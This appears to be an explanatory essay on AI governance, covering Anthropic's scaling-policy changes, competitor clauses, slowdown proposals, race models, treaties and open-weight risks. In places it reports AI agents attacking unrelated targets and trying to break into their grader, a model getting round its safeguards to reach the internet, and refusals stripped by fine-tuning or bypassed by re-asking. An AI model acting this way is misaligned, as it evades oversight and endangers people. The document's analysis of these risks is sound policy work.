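Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The early versions tied safeguards to what a model could do, regardless of what other companies did. Under the 2025 version, the company could release a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the next danger threshold or Anthropic had already put the stronger safeguards in place. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels", which implied that it would pause if it could not.

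There was an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces its history. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. The second version, in 2024, was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The promise was therefore already conditional, but many people took it as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

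Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, dated 24 February 2026, made the condition about rivals, previously in a footnote, central to the policy. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". When announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone.

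Williams and Freund point out that this reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals fell short. Now it begins with a more modest plan and adds to it if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. The reversal makes the most difference when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing:

| Rivals' safeguards | Anthropic's policy before version 3.0 | Anthropic's policy since |
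|---|---|---|
| All strong | Strong safeguards | Match the rivals |
| Some weak | May relax | Its own plan, unless it has a clear lead |
| Unknown | Strong safeguards | Its own plan, unless it has a clear lead |

### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has a table matching dangerous capabilities with safeguards. One row sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, provided that automation is plausibly the cause and further acceleration is likely. If a normal year of progress were worth a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the rate would be worth an 81-fold increase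 (9 × 9).

| Source of danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who misuse or steal the model | Run ambitious security research projects; get better at finding ways around its safeguards than the participants in its bug bounties | Make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe |
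| Insiders | Log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour | Make the same argument for malicious employees with full access |
| The model itself | Carry out systematic alignment assessments | Make a strong argument that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own |

Anthropic's own plan lists work to do, while the industry recommendations require results, so the company could finish everything on its list and still fall short of the recommended level of safety. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed one item, its goal for automated attack testing, on 6 October, almost three months early. The automated testing was compared with outside bug hunters attacking the company's filters for biological weapons, and beating them doesn't establish that a state-backed team would fail.

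Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendation by itself for two other dangers. The first is sabotage by a misaligned model, where Anthropic's own precautions are useful regardless of what rivals do. The second is that a model could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. Safeguards against this second danger need wide adoption to work well, but Anthropic keeps them anyway, having found the burden manageable. Its division between company plans and industry recommendations therefore depends at least as much on how burdensome a safeguard is as on the share of developers that must adopt it.

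### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Appendix A of the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations. In the first two, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
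| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it succeeds |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, available at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic has promised to delay only while it is in the lead. If a model needs eight months of safety work and the nearest competitor is three months behind, Anthropic has promised at most three months of delay. Its promise to match careful competitors no longer binds it if even one competitor is careless.

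Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the policy's appendix omits the situation he considers most likely, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong competitor with worse safeguards. He presumes that Anthropic would then go ahead as long as it thought its own safeguards were sufficiently better. If Anthropic justifies a high-risk decision partly by the risks from other companies' models, the policy requires it to explain the comparison in a risk report. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report.

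These promises may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models, having written a day earlier that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not appear to have met the threshold. Appendix A covers models that a company is about to develop as well as those it has, but Anthropic told investors only that it was still "evaluating the implications".

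### The DeepMind and OpenAI clauses

Google DeepMind took a similar position a year before Anthropic rewrote its policy. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, it described some safeguards as recommendations to the industry, because they help society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. It added that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether those organisations adopted similar ones, though it doesn't promise to act once they do. Version 3.1 retains the point about the benefit to society.

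OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company rewrote in April 2025, allows it to lower its requirements for a dangerous capability if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a model with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

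In the example of five developers, when attackers can switch models, one unguarded developer keeps the chance of disaster at 18.5%, so each of the other four could truthfully claim that relaxing its own safeguards adds nothing to the risk. But if all four relax and the fifth then complies, the risk stays at 18.5%, whereas it would have fallen to 2.0% if the four had kept their safeguards. A clause like OpenAI's can therefore remove the benefit of persuading the last holdout, unless the other companies restore their safeguards when it complies.

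If accidents at different developers are independent, relaxing safeguards does harm immediately. When four careful developers drop their safeguards because the fifth has none, the chance of disaster rises from 5.5% to 18.5%. A rival's carelessness is therefore a poor reason for a company to supervise its own agents less closely, and OpenAI's test of overall risk should prevent it from relaxing safeguards in this case.

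### Why weight security depends on rivals

The case for conditions is stronger when it comes to theft. A thief can strip the safeguards from stolen weights, just as users can with an open-weight model. RAND, an American research organisation, published a scale in 2024 that grades a company's defences by the attackers they should be able to stop:

| Security level | Attackers | Typical resources for one operation |
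|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

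RAND considered security level 5 (SL5) "currently not possible". Anthropic's policy recommends roughly SL4 for models that could automate research or stand in for rare experts in designing new biological weapons. According to Williams and Freund, SL4 has been only a recommendation for the industry since version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic itself commits to keeping the weaker protection it already had.

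A thief has no reason to attack the best-defended company if another one holds a comparable model. Suppose the leading company's model is worth 100 to a thief, a rival's is worth 80, and an attack on either has a 50% chance of success. The thief attacks the leader, for an expected gain of 50. If the leader improves its security until an attack has only a 5% chance of success, the thief attacks the rival instead, for an expected gain of 40. An attack on the leader is now 90% less likely to succeed, but the thief's expected gain has fallen by only 20%.

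If the rival's model were worth only 20, the thief's expected gain would fall to 10, a drop of four-fifths. A company far ahead of the others can therefore protect the public by itself, but when several companies are equal, better security at one mostly sends the thief to another. This supports Anthropic's decision to promise more when it has a clear lead. Every company still benefits from keeping its research secret, so some security makes sense even without an agreement.

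Anthropic would also relax its defences against the theft of its model weights by other members of a credible safety regime. It writes that security should be strong enough to stop the most capable attacker who is not bound by the rules. A member that stole a model would add little danger if it had to guard and supervise the model as carefully as the owner did. If the leading states all joined, the strongest attackers left outside might be criminal groups, and something close to SL3 could be enough. That would make membership easier for everyone, but a member that planned to steal a model and use it secretly would also face weaker defences.

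### Was Anthropic right to drop its promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, thinks a company shouldn't bind itself to stop alone. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he estimates that strong protection against state-backed thieves would have required Anthropic to pause development, potentially for years, or to offer its models only in very limited settings. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years.

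Karnofsky doubts that a pause would alarm the world into acting, because a company can lose confidence that a model is safe long before it can convince anyone that the model is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its model helping someone build a weapon was low. Over nine months later, after a randomised trial and much other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A pause in the meantime could have looked like a false alarm.

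Karnofsky also thinks the old policy made it harder to be honest. Staff knew that declaring a threshold crossed could force a ruinous pause, so they felt enormous pressure to find that their models fell short of it, though he doesn't believe they made unreasonable decisions. Anthropic's November announcement fits his argument, since the company declared a major threshold met nine months after removing the automatic pause. But it did so in a filing to investors, and misleading investors carries legal penalties, so the new policy may not fully explain the declaration.

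Mowshowitz draws a different lesson from the pressure on staff. If a company can't trust itself to measure a capability honestly when a pause depends on the result, he sees that as a sign that self-regulation has failed. He objects that version 3.0 has no gate a model must pass before release and that Anthropic decides whether its own "strong argument" is strong enough. People had also made important decisions relying on the old promises. He worries that Anthropic will stop maintaining the practical ability to pause and so won't seriously consider pausing when it should.

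Some later events should reduce that worry. In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) stated explicitly that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports an interruption of several weeks. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company halted the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. Anthropic can therefore still stop, but it is unclear whether it would do so for as long as a serious danger required if a rival were close behind.

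Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to support it on balance. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would break. But they believe Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. They also think a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation.

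### Do the clauses draw rivals upward?

Mengesha's paper on the coordination gap suggests that clauses about competitors mainly let companies relax their safeguards. OpenAI's clause supports this reading, because it describes when the company may lower its safeguards but doesn't commit it to raising them when a rival does better. DeepMind's clause gives reasons the company might not act. Anthropic, however, does promise in its appendix to do more.

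In principle, a promise to match a rival's safeguard can give that rival a reason to adopt it first. If one of the five developers in the accident example adopts the safeguard alone, the risk falls from 18.5% to 15.4%. If Anthropic has promised to match that developer, the risk falls to 12.2%. The rival also loses less business, because Anthropic takes on a similar cost.

This works only with rivals who would prefer shared restraint to a race. Karnofsky thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If he is right, Anthropic's promise to match its competitors will rarely apply, because it requires *every* relevant competitor to be safe. A condition that three of five developers comply would be easier to meet, and treaties often set a similar minimum number of members. None of the three companies has promised to act at such a threshold.

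The history of these policies is more encouraging than their clauses about rivals. After Anthropic published its framework in 2023, eleven other companies adopted similar ones, by Williams and Freund's count, and several laws now require similar policies. However, the version that spread appeared to be unconditional. Williams and Freund fear that companies which copied it will also copy Anthropic's retreat from it, but without adding Anthropic's new risk reports. Seven months after the retreat, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that at least one rival would still hold back a model.

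Executives now also commonly argue that nobody can act alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's October prospectus as making the same argument. On this reading, the company would bring in embedded evaluators by itself but wanted the rest of its plan for a slower pace to apply across the industry.

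### Checking whether a condition holds

Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell which scenario in Appendix A applies, and outsiders have even less. METR's investigation of whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's progress is the best test so far of how much an independent organisation can find out.

METR, which received an unredacted risk report and extensive private data, judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic's public account put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that the threshold had not yet been crossed in July. Cotra studied METR's public findings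 and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that it had been crossed by early November. Even experts with unusually good access to a cooperative company were therefore unsure whether the condition that two of the three scenarios depend on had been met.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A competitor would therefore have had much less evidence than METR did. Competitors' own promises might depend on Anthropic's progress, so a company may be unable to convince its rivals without helping them catch up.

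An independent reviewer could ease this problem by seeing the secret evidence and publishing only a verdict. Anthropic's policy already requires one when a model is highly capable and the public report leaves out important evidence. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewer, who can have no financial interest in Anthropic. But this review gives rivals evidence about Anthropic, and Anthropic needs equally good evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model to keep its promise to match them. Anthropic would need reviewers inside OpenAI, Google DeepMind and any Chinese developer that caught up, and it has no power to send them there.

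## Slowing frontier AI development

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned that AI progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

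A slowdown gives everyone more time, including people whose governments and companies did nothing to bring it about. The number of developers needed depends on how long the slowdown must last, because the benefit ends when a developer that hasn't slowed down catches up. One company can gain a few weeks or months by itself. A longer delay requires its American rivals to take part, and a delay of years requires China to take part as well. This order is an inference from how races work, but the best-known plan for a slowdown follows much the same one.

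### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026) set out that plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and gave two reasons for it. The first was that progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI had begun to help build its own successors. The second was an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet.

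He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers could not have learned much from the extra time. Today's models do both, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

| Step | Who must act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | One company | Give outsiders employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents |
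| Democratic coordination | Frontier developers in democratic countries, with government support | Agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress |
| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments, above all the US and China | Make agreements that each side can verify |

Embedded evaluators don't slow anything down, but if every frontier developer hosted them, they could supply the evidence about rivals that conditional promises need.

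*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) doubts that evaluators working inside AI companies would restrain even one company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf notes that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it. He argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the employee at the next desk earns will eventually apply for a job at the company, while an evaluator on a similar salary would depend on the same funders as the company. Karpf thinks the evaluators would probably end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. If he is right, rivals would also have little reason to believe the evaluators' reports.

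Antitrust law restricts coordination between companies when they agree with competitors to limit what they produce. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination will need government support for this reason. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid the problem because the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

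ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) ranks several possible forms of coordination with China by difficulty. The most feasible is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, would be hardest. Amodei argues that each side would lose little by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", much as Cold War limits on missiles left both sides able to deter an attack. By November the visible result was a US-China hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei credited to the White House.

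### From endorsements to a delayed training run

Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan on the day it appeared. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had taken the opposite position two days earlier. Politicians were less supportive. Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium and said the companies were responsible for making AI safe. David Sacks told the companies to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission.

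Sacks was right that a leading company can slow down without permission, and on 30 November Anthropic did so in a small way. It had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would give the company time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable, though safety research can go ahead. Over 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

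Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait longer, for 60 to 90 days, and to let an agency extend the wait. His proposed law would also prohibit training or deploying models that pass set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate how much time these waiting periods would gain. The median results are very uncertain, and they assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress:

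| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

Postponing the training run does much less. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. A promise to train later is therefore a poor measure of how much development will slow, unless research slows too.

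A few hours after Anthropic published its position, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a statement in which Altman explained that the limits could rise as safeguards improve and as people become more capable. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on the limits, so the proposal belongs with Amodei's second step. It also needs a way to measure how far a model exceeds people, which is difficult when the same model is far better than any expert at some tasks and worse at others.

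OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got round its safeguards and reached the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

People who want development to stop found all this far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had understood Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50, and regards the 14-day wait as an offer to slow to 85. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. The United States would then negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

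Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he and Lifland differ mainly over how long the safety work will take. Amodei speaks of a year or two, and American companies' lead over China might cover much of that time. Lifland expects the work to take many years, which is far longer than the American lead. On his view, a slowdown without China could not provide enough time to finish it.

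### What a six-month lead can buy

Suppose developer A is six months ahead of developer B and twelve months ahead of developer C. A's model has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if A deploys it today, and every three months of safety work halves that chance. B and C do no extra safety work and deploy as soon as they reach A's present level, and only the first deployment affects the risk of disaster.

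| Who waits, and for how long | First to deploy | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A | 20% |
| A, three months | A | 10% |
| A, just under six months | A | 5% |
| A, nine months | B | 20% |
| A and B, just under twelve months | A | 1.25% |

A can cut the risk by three-quarters without anyone's agreement, but if it waits longer, B deploys first and the risk returns to 20%. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, relays Anthropic's similar argument that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is". Once B joins the delay, the next deadline is C's arrival. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks a leading American company is seldom more than a few months ahead of its domestic rivals or six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

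The example leaves out one benefit of a long wait. If A publishes its safety methods and B uses them, B's model becomes safer too, so A's extra work isn't wasted. B's speed may also depend on A's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. If B advanced at half its normal speed while A waited, a six-month lead would last a year. However, B can keep copying what A has already released, so it might not slow much until it had nearly caught up.

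The arithmetic also assumes that A uses its lead for safety rather than to build something stronger. This is the weak point of a strategy that the blogger Scott Alexander defends as a last resort, in which careful companies race ahead and then use their lead to work on safety. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this works out the same as openly trying to dominate, since in both cases people who think of themselves as the good side decide that they must get there first. According to a passage quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander would prefer a mutual pause that includes governments, or failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He opposes a company stopping alone to raise the alarm. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees with him, because a company needs a lead and some market power to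 afford expensive precautions.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) argues that this debate ignores a better option. One company could stop its capability research, move those staff to alignment and products, invite others to follow, and resume if nobody did. In the example, A could try this for two months and still have four months of its lead. The two months of safety work would cut the risk from 20% to about 13% on these numbers. The attempt therefore sets A back less than its critics suggest. Its main drawback is that A uses up part of its lead that it could have saved for a later, more dangerous model.

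Irving also argues that a promise to pause if others do is no easier to obtain. A company would have to decide whether ambiguous evidence about its rivals met the condition, and companies seldom act on such evidence. Anthropic's Appendix A has the same difficulty.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled how competition reduces safety in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins the race. The winner avoids disaster with probability s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

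The outcome depends on what the teams know. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all of them choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. It becomes more likely to win by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth es more to it than a rival's. But it gives up ε of safety in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

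es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(ne − e + 1), with the same upper limit.

If everyone knows everything, only the gap Δ between the two strongest teams matters. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team must reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would rather let the leader win as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore afford

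s = Δ/e

again up to 1. This is the six-month example in another form: the larger the lead, the more safety the leader can afford. Here are the average chances of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more teams, more enmity and more information all make the race more dangerous. The finding about information is a difficulty for a plan that starts with embedded evaluators, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners that an uninformed team lacks. With less enmity the last two rows can change places, but having no information is always safest in this model.

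The same formulas give a rough estimate of how much a partial agreement would achieve. Suppose five teams all know one another's capabilities, and some of them form a pact to share their best system and stop competing among themselves. The average chance of disaster is 67% with no pact, 64% if two teams join, 56% with three and 38% with four. It falls to zero when all five join, because the model assumes that enough safety work removes every risk. On these assumptions, a slowdown that most developers accept is worth having, but the fifth team to join reduces the risk more than the other four combined.

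In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found that knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on the circumstances. One possible reason, based on the formula s = Δ/e, is that a leader can relax if it learns that its rivals are a year behind, but not if they are only a week behind. Evaluators could therefore do more good by publishing whether companies keep their safety promises than exactly how close the race is.

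The model also has only one race, with one winner and fixed capabilities. Real developers release a new AI system every few months and can see whether a rival kept its word last time. This repetition makes cooperation easier to sustain, unless the companies expect the next round to be decisive.

### Two draft treaties

In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty that would let development continue until auditors found a reason to stop it. That same year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a draft agreement that would stop dangerous development from the start.

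| | Conditional AI safety treaty | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join | States whose AI safety institutes would form an international network | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| What triggers the limits | Training above a computing threshold requires audits of the model, its security and the developer's governance; the network can order a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Training above 10²⁴ operations is illegal, as is further training of an existing model above 10²³ |
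| How members handle holdouts | Incentives to join | Denial of chips, sanctions and, if those fail, action against dangerous projects |

The conditional treaty requires less of its members, so more states might sign it. But a pause order binds only the developers overseen by the treaty's institutes. It protects people as long as those developers are ahead of everyone else, so its value depends heavily on whether both the United States and China are members. Members also have to agree on what counts as an unacceptable risk just when one of them would lose the most by stopping.

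MIRI's limits are extremely low by current standards. The threshold of 10²⁴ operations is a hundredth of the one in California's and New York's laws, and the draft would put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so an unmonitored cluster would be little use for a forbidden run. But a thousand H100s could finish one in a month. A holdout with a tiny fraction of the chips already smuggled into China could break the limit, so MIRI's proposal needs almost every owner of chips to comply.

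Better algorithms would also weaken this threshold, as they do the legal ones. At the sixfold rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁴ in about 31 months. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would find it much harder to discover a few researchers testing ideas on a small computer than to count chips. MIRI concedes that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist.

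### Chips that enforce the rules

States have cheated on arms treaties, and no government is likely to sign either of these treaties if it can't tell whether the others are cheating. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed building the checks into the hardware. An extra processor beside each AI chip would monitor what the chip does and compare it with agreed rules. A sealed enclosure would protect the chip and the processor from tampering. All parties could inspect the design, and changing the rules would require cryptographic signatures from whoever the agreement put in charge.

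Governments could have such chips produce signed reports of their work, which an inspector could use to confirm that nobody had trained a model above the limit. Alternatively, they could have the chips block forbidden work, so a member could not secretly break the agreement without first defeating the hardware.

Working chips don't guarantee that a state will stay in the agreement. It could withdraw openly, or build chips without the extra processor, and try to win a race. The paper includes a game-theoretic analysis of when that would be worthwhile. The condition can be rebuilt as follows. Let V be the value of the status quo under the agreement, W the value of winning the race and L the value of losing it. Let q be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, which is worth nothing, and p the chance of winning if it does not. A state stays if

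V ≥ (1 − q)[pW + (1 − p)L]

Take a state with a 75% chance of winning that expects a 10% chance of catastrophe, values victory at 1.5 times the status quo and considers losing worthless. With V = 1, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.01. Racing is very slightly better than staying, so the state is close to break-even. Small changes in its expectations would decide the matter:

| What changes | Value of racing | Does the state stay? |
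|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.01 | Barely not |
| Catastrophe is 20% likely | 0.90 | Yes |
| Catastrophe is impossible | 1.13 | No |
| Losing is worth half the status quo | 1.13 | No |
| Early detection cuts the chance of winning to 50% | 0.68 | Yes |

Only one of two rivals can win, so their chances add up to 100%. With the original values, an agreement between them is stable if neither has more than a 74% chance of winning. An agreement is therefore most secure between states that are fairly evenly matched, whereas a lone developer can do most for safety when it is far ahead. Export controls that widen the American lead could give the United States more time but also make it less willing to stay in a treaty.

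The last row of the table shows what the hardware contributes. If a state needs many months to replace its guarded chips, and the others notice at once, they can start racing before it gains much of a lead. But the condition also depends on each government's estimate of the danger, which the hardware can't correct. A government that thinks catastrophe is impossible will find racing worthwhile at odds that a worried government would refuse.

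A few designers and factories make most AI chips, so they could add the extra processor to nearly all new ones without the agreement of thousands of buyers. Chips already in use are a bigger obstacle, because none of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025 has the proposed hardware. Governments would have to register and inspect these chips in other ways, or wait several years until they are too old for frontier training. American and allied suppliers don't control China's factories, so China would also have to build the guarantees into Huawei's chips.

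## Limits on publishing model weights

Inspectors can't count copies of a file the way they can count AI chips. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, pass them on and run the model on a computer that nobody monitors. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, the developer permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. If somebody finds a dangerous ability a week after release, the developer can publish a safer version, but everyone who has the old one can keep using it.

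Anyone with a copy of the weights can also remove the model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by AISI that a few dozen training examples can strip the safeguards in minutes. Sometimes no retraining is needed. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

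A norm against publishing model weights is a weakest-link good, because every developer able to build a model with the dangerous ability must comply. This classification is an inference from how copying works. Attackers also do not always need a data centre. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, by 2025 models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were matching the frontier with a lag of a year or less.

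### The unilateralist's curse

A developer may publish a dangerous model because it mistakenly believes the benefits outweigh the risks. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, showed that such mistakes become more likely as more actors are able to make them. One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all four kept the secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and printed it.

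In the model, each of N agents can take some action that affects everyone, and all of them want what is best for everyone. Let V be the action's true value, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each agent sees only an estimate, V + d, where d is a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that the error is at most x, an agent wrongly approves a harmful action with probability

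p = 1 − F(−V)

All N agents hold back with probability (1 − p)ᴺ if their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If ten developers each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a release wise, the chance that at least one releases the weights is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With five developers it is 41%, and with twenty it is 88%. To lower the chance to 10% with ten developers, each developer's chance of error would have to fall to about 1%.

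Nobody in this model is selfish or biased towards publishing, but real developers also have commercial reasons to publish. Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other companies run Kimi K3 on their own machines.

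### When developers make the same mistake

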